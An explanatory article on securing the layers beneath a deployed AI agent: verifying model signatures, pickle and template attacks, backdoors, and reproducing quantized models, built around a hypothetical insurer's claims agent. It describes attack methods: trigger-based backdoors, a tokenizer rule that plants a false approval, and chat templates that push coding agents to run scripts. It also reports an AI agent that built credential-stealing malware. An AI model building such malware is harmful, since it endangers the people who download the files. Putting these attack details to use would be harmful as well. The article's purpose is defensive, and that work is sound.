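# Substrate-layer controls for AI systems: model provenance, compute environment integrity and training data governance

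## The parts beneath a deployed AI agent, and why application controls do not cover them

Substrate-layer controls check and protect the parts of an AI system beneath the application: the model, the machines that run it and the data used to train it. An organization that deploys an AI agent usually builds only the application. It writes the agent's instructions, decides which databases the agent may open and logs what the agent does. Another company made the model, a third often owns the computers, and in many cases only the model's developer knows what the training data contained. Most of the methods for these controls come from older fields, chiefly software supply-chain security, hardware security and data governance.

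### An insurer's claims agent

A hypothetical insurer wants software to settle household claims. Its agent reads the claim form, looks up the policy, and then pays the claim, refuses it or passes it to a member of staff. The agent is allowed to pay up to €2,000 without approval. The insurer builds it on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. The developer's original files need more hardware than the insurer wants to pay for, so the insurer uses a 4-bit copy compressed by a third party. It fine-tunes that copy on 20,000 of its own past claims and runs the fine-tuned model on eight GPUs rented from a cloud provider.

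The weights are the numbers that determine how a language model turns an input into an output, and a large model has tens or hundreds of billions of them. Training sets them automatically. A program repeatedly gives the model a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specific body of text, here the old claims. Inference is the use of the finished model, with the weights held fixed.

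The compression in this example is quantization, which stores each weight at lower numerical precision. Storing 70 billion weights at 4 bits each instead of 16 reduces their size from about 140 gigabytes to about 35. The lower precision slightly changes the results of the model's calculations and occasionally changes its answer.

A model on its own only returns text. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) describes an agent as a language model embedded in a harness, the software that gives the model its context, turns its outputs into actions and keeps track of the work between steps. In the insurer's case, the model outputs "approve, €640" and the harness makes the payment.

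A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. A model signature is a cryptographic statement by an identified party over the hashes of a model's files. Anyone who downloads the files can use it to check who signed them and whether they have changed since. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a backdoored claims model might approve any claim that contains a certain odd phrase and handle all the others properly. Researchers showed in 2017 that a maliciously trained model can pass standard validation and still respond to its maker's trigger. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) lists this work among the reasons to treat models as a supply-chain risk.

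### Truong's two layers and the Agentic Trust Framework

Narnaiezzsshaa Truong, in a 2026 paper on enterprise agents, divides the controls on an agent into a governance layer and a substrate layer. The governance layer holds policy enforcement, compliance mapping, accountability structures, audit trails and the allocation of decision rights. Truong puts five items in the substrate layer, and for the insurer they come to roughly this:

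- Model provenance is evidence of who made the model, from what, and how it has changed since. The insurer's chain of evidence passes through the developer, the compressor and its own engineers.
- Compute environment integrity means that the rented servers, and the software on them, are in the state the insurer expects.
- Training data governance covers the developer's original training text as well as the 20,000 claims.
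- Fine-tuning drift management deals with unintended changes that later training brings. A model that has absorbed 20,000 old decisions may also have picked up the habits of whoever made them.
- Foundational model supply-chain security protects the route by which the base model reaches the insurer, including the hosting site and the programs that open the files.

The second item is bigger than it looks. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that people use in production to build and run AI systems. Those projects depend on 11,508 further packages, and the whole stack contains about 392 million lines of code. It has nearly four lines of dependency code for every line in the projects people chose to use.

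"Substrate layer" is Truong's label, not an established standard, and its meaning varies even within Truong's work. Another of Truong's white papers uses "substrate" for the execution environment, the agent's memory and the mesh that coordinates agents, and a further text uses it for an enforcement layer that acts on outputs before they reach anyone. Cesarano and Monperrus use it for the containers, build systems and monitoring tools that every stage of an AI system shares. An auditor who finds the word in a contract should ask for a definition. The division into weights, machines and training data is useful under any name, because somebody has to be responsible for each of them.

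Truong supports the case for lower-layer controls with a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Token Security. In the previous twelve months, 65% of organizations had a security incident involving an AI agent, and 82% had found at least one agent that their security or IT teams didn't know was running. Neither figure separates incidents that began in the weights, the machines or the training data from incidents in which an agent had too much access. The survey is therefore good evidence that agents need governing, but the case for lower-layer controls needs other support.

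Truong uses the Agentic Trust Framework as an example of the upper layer. The framework appeared in February 2026 in the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework*, and its lead developer is Josh Woodruff of MassiveScale.AI. It applies to AI agents the security principle of "zero trust", which means verifying every request and trusting nothing by default. In April the Alliance announced an agreement to take over stewardship of the framework, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI*.

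The framework has five elements, each with five requirements. Identity gives every agent a unique identifier, cryptographic credentials, a named owner and a declared purpose. Behaviour covers logging, attributing each action to an agent, and raising alarms when an agent departs from its normal pattern. Data governance checks the agent's inputs and outputs, for instance for personal data or planted instructions. Segmentation restricts the agent to listed resources and actions, and limits the rate and size of those actions. Incident response includes a kill switch that must work in under a second.

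Agents also move up through four levels of autonomy. An "intern" only reads and reports, a "junior" acts after human approval, a "senior" acts within limits and notifies people afterwards, and a "principal" runs its own domain. The insurer's agent would be a senior. The Alliance lists customer refunds within limits among the uses at that level, which is close to what the insurer has in mind.

Truong calls the framework "necessary but not sufficient", arguing that it covers the governance layer comprehensively but does not address the substrate. It is easy to accept that the framework is necessary, because an agent with a genuine model can still follow a malicious instruction hidden in a claim form, which a substrate check would not prevent.

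### What the application can observe

Application controls work on requests, outputs and actions. In the insurer's case, they cover the claim form, the decision and the payment, but these are not enough to establish three things the insurer needs to know.

Application controls do not establish which weights produced an output. The harness sends text to a serving program and gets text back, along with a model name that somebody typed into a configuration file. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a quantized or recompiled copy often circulates under the original's name, although its numerical behaviour differs. They also describe routing rules that can send production traffic to another version of a model without changing any file. The insurer's log would show the same model name before and after such a switch.

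Whoever controls the operating system of an ordinary host server can read and rewrite the memory that holds the model's weights. A changed weight raises no error, because the arithmetic still runs with the new number. If the harness writes its log on the same machine, an intruder with this control can edit the log too.

Training data is the hardest of the three parts to inspect. A backdoored claims model can behave identically to a clean one on every input except those that contain a trigger. Until such an input arrives, a log of inputs and outputs would be the same for both models, or have the same statistics, since language models usually choose their words with some randomness. The insurer therefore cannot determine from the log which model it has. Even when the trigger arrives, the log only gains another approved claim for a plausible amount.

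Behavioural monitoring has the same problem. The framework requires a baseline of normal operation, but if the model was already faulty when the insurer recorded the baseline, the fault counts as normal. If behaviour changes later, monitoring may detect the change without showing its cause. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a system that looks up documents before answering. Its answers got worse in the same two weeks that its operators re-indexed the documents, tightened an output filter and edited the instructions, while response times and error rates stayed healthy. Unless the system tags each response with the versions of the components that produced it, nobody can tell which change caused the decline.

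### Why nobody can simply read the model

Reviewers cannot work out what a model does by inspecting its weights as they would inspect a program. Cesarano and Monperrus explain why by dividing the contents of an AI system into symbolic and trained artifacts. Symbolic artifacts, such as training scripts, prompt templates and container images, specify behaviour through explicit logic, so a reviewer can work out what they do by reading them or regenerating them from source. Trained artifacts, which include weights and all their fine-tuned, merged and quantized versions, encode behaviour in numbers shaped by data and chance.

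The insurer's agent contains both kinds. The rule that payments above €2,000 need approval is a line of code in the harness, and an auditor can find it, read it and check that it runs. The model's tendency to believe one account of a burst pipe and doubt another is spread over billions of weights, so there is no equivalent line for the auditor to read. Experiments on a model can still reveal a good deal about it, and Cesarano and Monperrus claim only that inspection alone does not.

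The hash of a model file authenticates the file but carries no information about how the model was made. For ordinary software, an independent party can check this with a reproducible build. They compile the same source code in the same environment and should get an identical program, so a mismatch exposes tampering. This check does not work for model training. Computers round their intermediate results, so the sum of three numbers depends slightly on which two they add first, and the order of operations across many GPUs varies from run to run. These differences compound over millions of steps. Two runs of the same procedure on the same machines therefore end with different weights, and a mismatch is not evidence of tampering.

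An attacker could therefore break into a developer's training cluster and plant a backdoor there. The resulting model would carry valid signatures, because the legitimate system signed it, and nobody could expose the tampering by repeating the run. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that signed records of the training process shift trust from the model to whoever signs them. They suggest that a second party repeat the deterministic steps, such as preparing data, converting file formats and quantizing, and compare hashes. Only the training step would then have to rest on evidence about who ran it, on what machine and with what data. This reassures the insurer much more about the compressor, whose quantizing can be checked this way, than about the developer.

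### Do limits on the agent make this unnecessary?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that it matters much. Even if the model has a backdoor, the agent cannot pay more than €2,000 at a time or reach the payroll system, and it stops when someone presses the switch. The framework requires caps on the effect of each action and on cumulative impact, and both apply regardless of why the agent misbehaves. To the sceptic, limits that work equally well against a poisoned model, a hijacked server and an ordinary mistake look like better value than three separate investigations into causes the insurer may never establish.

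Liu's report gives this view some support. Liu argues that planted instructions, over-broad access to tools and corrupted memory all arise where model output meets external action, and that controls on the model alone handle them badly. The harness is also the part that a deploying institution can change. Liu cites an early demonstration in which a loop of repeated attempts and checks around GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, raised its score on a coding test from 48.1% to 95.1% without changing the model's weights. That result concerns how capable an agent is, not whether anyone has tampered with its model.

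Limits only stop what the insurer has forbidden, and a claims agent does its worst harm through things it is allowed to do. Suppose the agent pays 300 claims a day at an average of €600, or €180,000 in all, and the insurer sets the daily cap at €250,000 to leave room for extra claims after storms. A backdoor that lets through five false claims a day at €1,900 each adds €9,500 to the daily total. Every payment is under the individual limit and the total stays far below the cap, yet over 250 working days the loss comes to about €2.4 million. Lowering the cap would stop honest payments before it stopped the false ones, because it applies to all payments alike.

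Wrongful refusals are even harder to catch this way. A model that has learned to reject valid claims from certain postcodes moves no money, so transaction limits don't apply. The Alliance similarly acknowledges "incorrect analysis" as one of the remaining risks for agents at the lowest level, which cannot change anything.

Application controls can limit the size of a loss, but they don't rule out losses within that limit. Whether to spend much on checking a model's history therefore depends on what the agent does. The expense is probably justified for an agent that makes hundreds of payment decisions a day, mostly unwatched, but may not be for one that sorts incoming post into folders.

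### Where the layers overlap

Truong's statement that the framework leaves the substrate unaddressed is a little too strong. The framework's data governance element requires data lineage, which the Alliance describes as tracking data provenance through the agent pipeline. Whether that includes the provenance of training data is open to interpretation. Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026), a self-assessment and not an audit, measured the company's Agent Governance Toolkit against the framework and counted all 25 requirements as addressed. It marked data lineage as only partly met, because the toolkit records what an agent did but not where its training or reference data came from. Microsoft evidently takes the requirement to cover such data. However, it treats lineage as a requirement for principal agents, one level above the insurer's. A product can also apparently count the requirement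 as addressed without recording where the data came from.

The upper and lower layers also connect when an agent's model changes. RuleMesh, a compliance software vendor, reports in its summary of the framework, *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026), that a change to the underlying model resets an agent's trust evaluation entirely. If that is right, the upper layer's rule depends on the lower layer, because someone has to notice the change before the evaluation can be reset.

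The Alliance covers the lower layer in other documents. Version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix lists 247 control objectives for cloud-based AI and has a Model Security section with 13 controls on model integrity, weight protection and inference security, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance's *Threat Modeling OpenAI's Responses API with the MAESTRO Framework* describes the Alliance's threat-modelling method, which treats foundation models, data operations and infrastructure as separate layers. The gap Truong describes is therefore in one framework, and an organization that adopts only that framework will have the same gap.

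### Who can verify what

None of the four parties behind the insurer's agent can check all of it. Each has direct knowledge of its own step and relies on the others for information about the rest.

| Party | Can verify for itself | Has to take on trust | Evidence it can hand on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | The data it collected, its own training run, the hashes of the files it published | What others do to the files after download | Signature over the files, training data documentation, test results |
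| Compressor | That its download matches the developer's hashes; the tool and settings it used to reach 4 bits | The developer's training data; the absence of a backdoor in the original | Hashes of the files before and after, and the exact conversion recipe |
| Cloud provider | The state of its servers, firmware and GPUs; which of its staff have access | Whether the insurer loaded the model it meant to load | Independent security audits, hardware-signed reports of what a machine loaded |
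| Insurer | That its download matches the compressor's hashes; the 20,000 claims; its own fine-tuning run; the agent's answers in tests | The developer's training data; the compressor's honesty, unless it repeats the conversion; the rented machines, unless the hardware supplies proof | Records of all of the above for its auditor |

The compressor is hard to classify. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines a model provider as a party that develops, trains and distributes models, and the compressor does no training. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), comes closer because its definition includes anyone who significantly modifies an existing model for distribution. However, the definition leaves unclear whether a reduction from 16 bits to 4 is significant. The compressor could therefore plausibly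 argue that neither document applies to it, even though it converted every weight in the insurer's model.

Under CoSAI's principle, each component should have exactly one accountable party. When a customer runs its own choice of model on rented infrastructure, that party is mostly the customer, which is fully accountable for "training data governance and model behavior". The insurer can meet this responsibility for its 20,000 claims, but it is also accountable for the far larger body of text that the developer used, which it has never seen.

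Evidence from suppliers narrows the distance. CoSAI recommends that a model provider supply, at a minimum, documentation of the model and its training data, bias evaluations, adversarial test results and an inventory of software components. A cloud provider should supply an independent audit report on its security controls, a summary of penetration tests and incident-handling commitments. The insurer can write these demands into its contract with its cloud provider. Its only agreement with the developer is probably a licence it accepted on download, and it may know whoever compressed the model only by a username on a hosting site.

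## Checking that model files are the ones the developer published

Anybody can register a username on a hosting site, so before the insurer tests the model's behaviour, it has to check whether the files on its disk are the ones the developer released. A digital signature from the developer settles this almost completely, but many developers still do not provide one.

Suppose the insurer wants to repeat the compression itself, starting from the developer's original 16-bit files. These files are on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models. On a hub, each publisher has an account and each model has a repository, which is a folder of files with a recorded history of changes.

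### The procedure

1. Choose the publisher and the exact version. Take the account name from the developer's own website, not from the hub's search results. Write down the identifier of one particular revision, because "the latest version" may mean different files tomorrow.
2. Download that revision and its signature file, without opening the model in any program.
3. Compute the hash of every file. The usual function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal digits. At one gigabyte per second, 140 gigabytes take a little over two minutes.
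4. Verify the signature over the manifest, the publisher's list of file names and hashes. Then compare the hashes in the manifest with the ones just computed.
5. Check who signed. A stranger's signature verifies just as cleanly as the developer's. For its Granite models, IBM gives a command in which the user names both the expected signer, an IBM email address, and the login service that vouches for that address.
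6. Refuse to load the model if anything fails. The deployment script should do this by itself, since an engineer with a deadline may be tempted to carry on.

The insurer should repeat the check whenever the files change hands. Google recommends verifying a model when it reaches a hub, when somebody selects it for an application, and when another team trains it further. The verification program is also a download, and NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* advises checking its hash before installing it.

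### One signature for the whole bundle

The main format for this is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues) explains that an OMS signature file contains the hash of every file in the release and one signature over the entire list. The signature file is stored alongside the model, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage anything. It also contains the information needed to verify the signature, such as a public key or a certificate.

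The list includes small files that people tend to forget. For example, a developer's release might have eight files: four with weights and one each for the tokenizer, the configuration, the chat template and the generation settings. The tokenizer splits text into pieces and replaces each with a number, because a model computes only with numbers. Its file can also hold rules that rewrite text before the tokenizer splits it, for example to standardize unusual characters.

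An attacker who controls a download mirror could add one rule to the tokenizer file of a model that an insurer uses to process claims. In any claim containing the phrase "as per the blue ledger", the rule replaces that phrase with "the claims manager has already approved this claim". The model then receives a false statement of approval, but its weights are unchanged and the insurer's log stores the claim as the customer wrote it.

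If the developer had signed only the weights, all four weight files would match and the insurer would load the model. With OMS, only seven of the eight hashes match, so the check fails. The attacker can write the new tokenizer's hash into the manifest, but then the signature no longer matches the manifest, and making a new signature requires the developer's key.

Signing each file separately would stop the added rule but would still let an attacker combine files that the developer never released together. The attacker could put the signed tokenizer from last year's model beside this year's weights. Every signature would be genuine, but a number that used to stand for one word might now stand for another. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this kind of mixing as a reason against per-file signatures. In its demonstration with an IBM Granite model, the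 user signs the whole folder and then deletes the configuration file. Verification fails even though the weights are unchanged.

### Who holds the key

A signature is only as good as the checker's grounds for believing that the key belongs to the publisher. OMS leaves the publisher to choose among three arrangements:

- The publisher can use a certificate from a certificate authority, either a public one or its own company's. Anyone who trusts the authority can then trust the key, as with secure websites.
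- It can issue a certificate to itself, or simply use a bare key. This costs nothing, but the insurer has to obtain the public key by some route that an attacker doesn't control. A key posted next to the model is worthless for this purpose, because an impostor would post one too.
- It can sign "keylessly" through Sigstore, an open-source signing project. A key still exists, but nobody has to keep it.

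In keyless signing, an employee or an automated training job logs in to an identity provider, such as the company's login service. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the login and issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model. The signing program signs the manifest, and a public log records the signature and the certificate. Someone who checks the model a year later will find that the certificate has expired, but the log entry shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

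The log also helps the publisher detect unauthorized signatures. If a rogue employee signs an unapproved model in the company's name, the signature appears in the public log. This doesn't prevent the abuse, and the company will catch it only if someone there watches for unexpected entries. Keyless signing also replaces the risk of a stolen key with the risk of a stolen login.

### Who signs

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Its illustration of the catalogue's "signed" badge shows Llama 3.1, a model that Meta trained. Because the certificate is NVIDIA's, the signature covers only what NVIDIA published and doesn't show that Meta approved the files. IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, though it still describes the feature as experimental in its instructions. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for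 all the company's Command models on Hugging Face.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial in which Kaggle, Google's model hub, automatically signs each model during upload with the uploader's Kaggle identity, checks the signature itself and displays the result. This provides signatures for publishers who would never install a signing tool, but anyone who takes over a publisher's Kaggle account can presumably get one too.

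*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) found almost no signatures across Hugging Face. Publishers made 2.02 million recorded changes to the sampled repositories in 2023 and signed about 1,240 of them. Only 296 of those signatures were valid, or about one for every 6,800 changes. The count is a poor guide to the share of models with an OMS signature today, because it predates OMS and concerns signatures on individual changes, which don't cover a complete model.

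Their comparison with other software registries is less outdated. Maven Central, which distributes Java packages, requires signatures, and 97.1% of its files had one in 2023. None of the other three registries reached 2%. Registry rules had a visible effect on signing, but well-known attacks such as the SolarWinds compromise of 2020 had none in any registry.

If the same is true of models, much depends on who owns Hugging Face. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA is expected to buy the hub for $12.93 billion. NVIDIA, which signs everything it publishes, would then decide whether millions of other people's models need signatures. Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) says that since June 2026, publishers have been able to upload from automated build systems without storing a secret there.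 This makes the upload safer, but downloaders still need a signature to check the files.

### Files that run code

Some model files are programs that run when opened, so the procedure verifies the files before anything loads them.

When loading a model file runs malicious code, the cause is usually pickle, Python's general way of saving objects. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding an object that a small interpreter inside Python carries out. One instruction fetches a function by name and another calls it. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *DITTO* that an attack file only has to fetch the function that runs operating-system commands and call it with a command of the attacker's choice. The command runs before the model is used. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists eight common ways of saving a model that allow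 code to be inserted, including PyTorch's standard save function.

Safetensors is a file format designed to let programs load a model without running code from the file. Each file begins with a table that gives the name, numeric type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file is the weights themselves. The file has no instructions to execute, so a program loads the weights by copying them into memory.

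Some publishers still use pickle, however. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Many publishers keep an old pickle copy in the same repository as a safetensors one. According to *PickleBall* (2025), repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month. The insurer should therefore download only the safetensors files, by name.

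When only a pickle file exists, users have two partial defences, restricted loaders and scanners. Restricted loaders permit only functions on an approved list, so they also block harmless models that need other functions. One such loader, PickleBall, refused 51 of the 252 harmless models in its own evaluation. Scanners look for suspicious instructions without running them, but they can miss attacks and flag harmless models. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, raised a false alarm on 177 of 706 harmless models. Another scanner, ModelScan, missed every attack that disguised a function by altering the table in which Python looks up its name. Qin and colleagues' own tool caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark, with false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless ones. That is a large improvement, but attackers have not yet had time to work around the tool.

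A safe weights format protects only the weights file. The same repository may contain Python code that the model supposedly needs, and some loading programs run it if the user turns on an option called "trust_remote_code". That option should stay off unless somebody has read the code.

### Rigged models and impostors

Two early cases are now standard warnings. In 2023, Mithril Security altered GPT-J, an open-source model, to give false historical facts and uploaded it to Hugging Face as a demonstration under the name PoisonGPT. SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown* says the model passed benchmarks and gave false answers only to specific prompts. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. Their files contained code that ran on loading, which the attackers used to target the user's computer rather than to change the model's answers.

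The incidents of autumn 2026 are mostly of the second kind, and several involve impersonation. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reported on 31 October that many fakes of well-known models had appeared on Hugging Face. People who thought they were running Qwen2, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, were mining cryptocurrency for someone else. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

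On 24 November JFrog found a fake Llama model that stole passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) explains that the model's configuration file directed the loading program to the attacker's Python code, which ran before any weights were read if the user had switched on "trust_remote_code". An AI agent had built the malware and published its own credentials by testing it on its own machine. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded a model with no weights, and Hugging Face's scanning gave no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

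A more inventive attack came to light three days later. The security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories and found five rigged models in GGUF, a format popular for running compressed models on a personal computer. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that two of the files had a remote-control program for Windows attached after the last of the weights, in a section which model software does not read. The program was inactive at first. A GGUF file also contains a chat template, a short script that arranges each conversation into the text the model processes. On 26 November the publisher changed the template so that the models began every reply with a command to unpack and start the program. 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* adds that the user still had to paste the command into a terminal.

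The other three models targeted coding agents. If the user typed "What is", the template inserted an instruction for the agent to download and run a script. People had downloaded the five models 2,807 times before Hugging Face removed them. The safetensors format would not have helped much against malicious templates, since models in that format also rely on a template, kept in a separate file.

Star and download counts do not show that a model is authentic either. At the end of November, attackers posted 3,501 fake application pages on Hugging Face and linked them to GitHub repositories. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the attackers' accounts had given one another about 340,000 stars.

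Signatures would have been of limited help here. The uploader of the fake Qwen2 couldn't have produced a signature from Alibaba, but as long as genuine models are often unsigned, a missing signature doesn't show that a model is fake. The two template-attack accounts were publishing under their own names and could have signed everything. Recorded hashes would have helped somewhat more. A user who had pinned an earlier revision would still have had the dormant program, but would not have received the template that activated it.

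Someone else can also take over a publisher's name. If a company deletes its account and the hub allows someone else to register the name, every script that fetches the model by name will get whatever the new owner uploads. Pinned hashes stop this, and so does a signature tied to the company's own login service, which the new owner doesn't control. A signature tied to the hub account, as in the Kaggle trial, might not stop it.

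Few developers who use published models seem to check where they came from. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that a public security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of them in more than 5,000 projects. One sentiment classifier with over 655,000 downloads appeared in 449 projects. They then looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that use flagged models, and none of the patterns included a check of where the model came from. The flags came from scanners, which raise many false alarms, so a good number of these models may be harmless. A search for recurring patterns would also miss a check that only a handful of developers perform, though it would have found one that was normal practice.

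### Signed records of how a model was made

A signed build record supplies the history that a model signature leaves out: it is a signed statement of the inputs and steps that produced a file. (Much of the literature calls it an attestation, a word that also covers hardware reports about what a machine is running.)

Ordinary software has two well-established tools for checking that a file is the one its developer published. In-toto is a common format for records that identify a file by its hash and contain claims about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the process that produces the record. Its lowest build level requires only that a record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it. The third also requires the service to keep the signing key out of reach of the people whose build it is running, so that an engineer can't forge a record.

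The insurer could apply this to its own fine-tuning. When the run finishes, the training service writes a statement with the hashes of the new weights, the base model and the file of 20,000 claims, along with the version of the training script, the settings and the start and end times. It signs the statement and stores it with the model. Two years later, an auditor can confirm that the archived claims file has the recorded hash. The auditor still has to trust the training service that the run used this file, because nobody can repeat the training and compare the results. It therefore matters whether the service or the engineer wrote the statement.

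*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that checks such records before a model can enter any trusted environment, whether for training, fine-tuning or deployment. Each model comes with claims about its training, such as data, code and hardware, and its release, such as file format, embedded code and scan results. The gate verifies the signatures, checks that the claims refer to exactly these files, and runs its own scans. It then admits, blocks or quarantines the model. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model that has no identified signer and is in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing, so that the team can ask for a signature or convert the file.

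This is a short position paper with planned experiments and no results yet. The experiments include replaying a known attack on a PyTorch package and running the gate on malicious models collected from Hugging Face. Because signatures are so rare, a strict gate would quarantine most of what a team wants to download, and people who release models from quarantine all day soon stop reading the reasons. The gate would probably work better at first inside a single company, which can require records from its own training teams.

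*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records from the training documents to each individual answer, with every record containing the hash of the one before. An auditor could work back through the chain from a disputed answer. The paper is one person's draft, submitted to the body that sets internet standards. It has no official standing, and the March 2026 version expired in October.

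### Provenance before behaviour

A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key or login signed these exact files, but not that the model is safe or that the signer is honest. If Mithril had signed PoisonGPT under its own name, the files would have passed every cryptographic check. An honest signer can also be mistaken, and Google assumes in its guarantee that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

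In joint guidance from October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise against testing a model as a substitute for checking its provenance. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, they tell organizations to "establish provenance before behavior", because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". A test result applies only to the files that were tested. Unless the insurer can show that the files in production are the ones that were tested, it can't rely on its own results or on a published safety evaluation of the developer's original.

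The guidance for a model without a signature is to record its integrity as an open risk. A failed signature check should stop a deployment, but if a missing signature did too, the insurer could use almost no open-weight models. A good entry in the risk register would list the hashes of all the files, the account and revision they came from, the date, why they were accepted without a signature, and who accepted them. Although the hashes can't show that the files were genuine when downloaded, the insurer can use them to check whether anything has changed since and, if the hub later removes the model as a fake, to establish within minutes whether it has those files.

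The insurer's 4-bit copy needs such an entry even if both the developer and the compressor sign their work, because a compressor's signature on its own output does not link that output to the original (Liu and Tsai, 2026, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*).

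## Tracing compressed, merged and fine-tuned copies to their source

Quantization changes every weight file, so none of the weight files in the insurer's 4-bit copy match the hashes the developer signed. A signature from whoever compressed the model doesn't rule out tampering, because they could add a backdoor to the weights and still produce a valid signature.

But a second party can repeat the quantization and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai measured how well this works for the compressed models that people download.

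### Rebuilding a compressed model

Liu and Tsai studied GGUF files, which people commonly make with the open-source program llama.cpp. At 4 bits, the program divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each block and a whole number from 0 to 15 for each weight. Multiplying the two gives roughly the original weight (some formats also add an offset). With a scale of 0.02, a stored 7 stands for 0.14. The program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. When two candidates are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it picks, which may also change the stored numbers.

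To reproduce a compressed model byte for byte, a second party needs the full-precision weights, the precision chosen for each part of the model, and the tokenizer and other small files. It often also needs an importance matrix, a set of statistics about which weights matter most, collected by whoever compressed the model by running it on sample text. It also needs to know which version of llama.cpp was used and the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings it was built with.

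In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no model weights, and none of the other 198, which came from 61 publishers, recorded enough for a bit-for-bit rebuild. Of these, 148 lacked only a record of the program's version and build. The GGUF format has no field for the build, so a repository could pass this part of the check only through its model card, the page that describes the model. Nineteen cards named the llama.cpp release, but none named the compiler, the processor or the arithmetic setting that turned out to matter.

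The figure of 0 out of 198 measures what publishers disclose, and many of the files may still be reproducible. Liu and Tsai tested this on four repositories from one publisher who discloses more than most, with a 4-bit and an 8-bit file in each. The information on the model cards was enough to reproduce one of the eight files. With two omitted settings supplied, seven of the eight matched on an x86 machine, the type of processor in most servers:

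- The precision of each part of the model. "Q4_K_M", the usual label for a 4-bit file, names a standard mixture of precisions, but the publisher had changed the mixture in three of the four models.
- Floating-point contraction. A processor can calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, or in two operations and round twice. The results occasionally differ in the last digit, which is enough to change a block's scale.

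The eighth file came from an older release of llama.cpp that adapted itself to the processor it was compiled on. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, but none reproduced the file. On an Arm processor only five files matched, because the two processor types store blocks of zeros differently in two of the 8-bit models.

These results are fairly encouraging for the insurer. An engineer can find both settings by trial, because the compressed file's header lists the precision of each part and contraction is either on or off. The comparison should cover only the weight data, since llama.cpp can write local file paths into the header. But the importance matrix has to come from whoever compressed the model. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same sample text, none of its 186 entries exactly matched those in the published version, and using it changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (blocks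 of weights).

### What the compressor should record

Liu and Tsai recommend that the compressor sign a list of its inputs, from which anyone can repeat the conversion. In practice the list should contain:

- the hash of the full-precision files, and the developer's revision they came from
- the precision of every tensor, not just the label
- the hash of the importance matrix, with the matrix itself available for download
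- the llama.cpp release, compiler, processor type and build settings
- the hashes of the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata

The compressor should also turn contraction off. In Liu and Tsai's test, doing so raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within the noise. As of September 2026, a proposal to turn contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still open. If one independent party repeats the conversion and posts a signed result in a public log, the insurer and other users can rely on that result instead of repeating the conversion themselves.

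Liu and Tsai show that it is unsafe to accept a rebuild that only nearly matches the original. Even untampered builds differ slightly between machines, and in a model with 1.5 billion weights an attacker could hide about two million small changes within that variation. A targeted attack needs far fewer. By making tiny changes to the numbers that represent a single word, Liu and Tsai got a model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistical tests would have flagged the changes, but an exact comparison of hashes would have.

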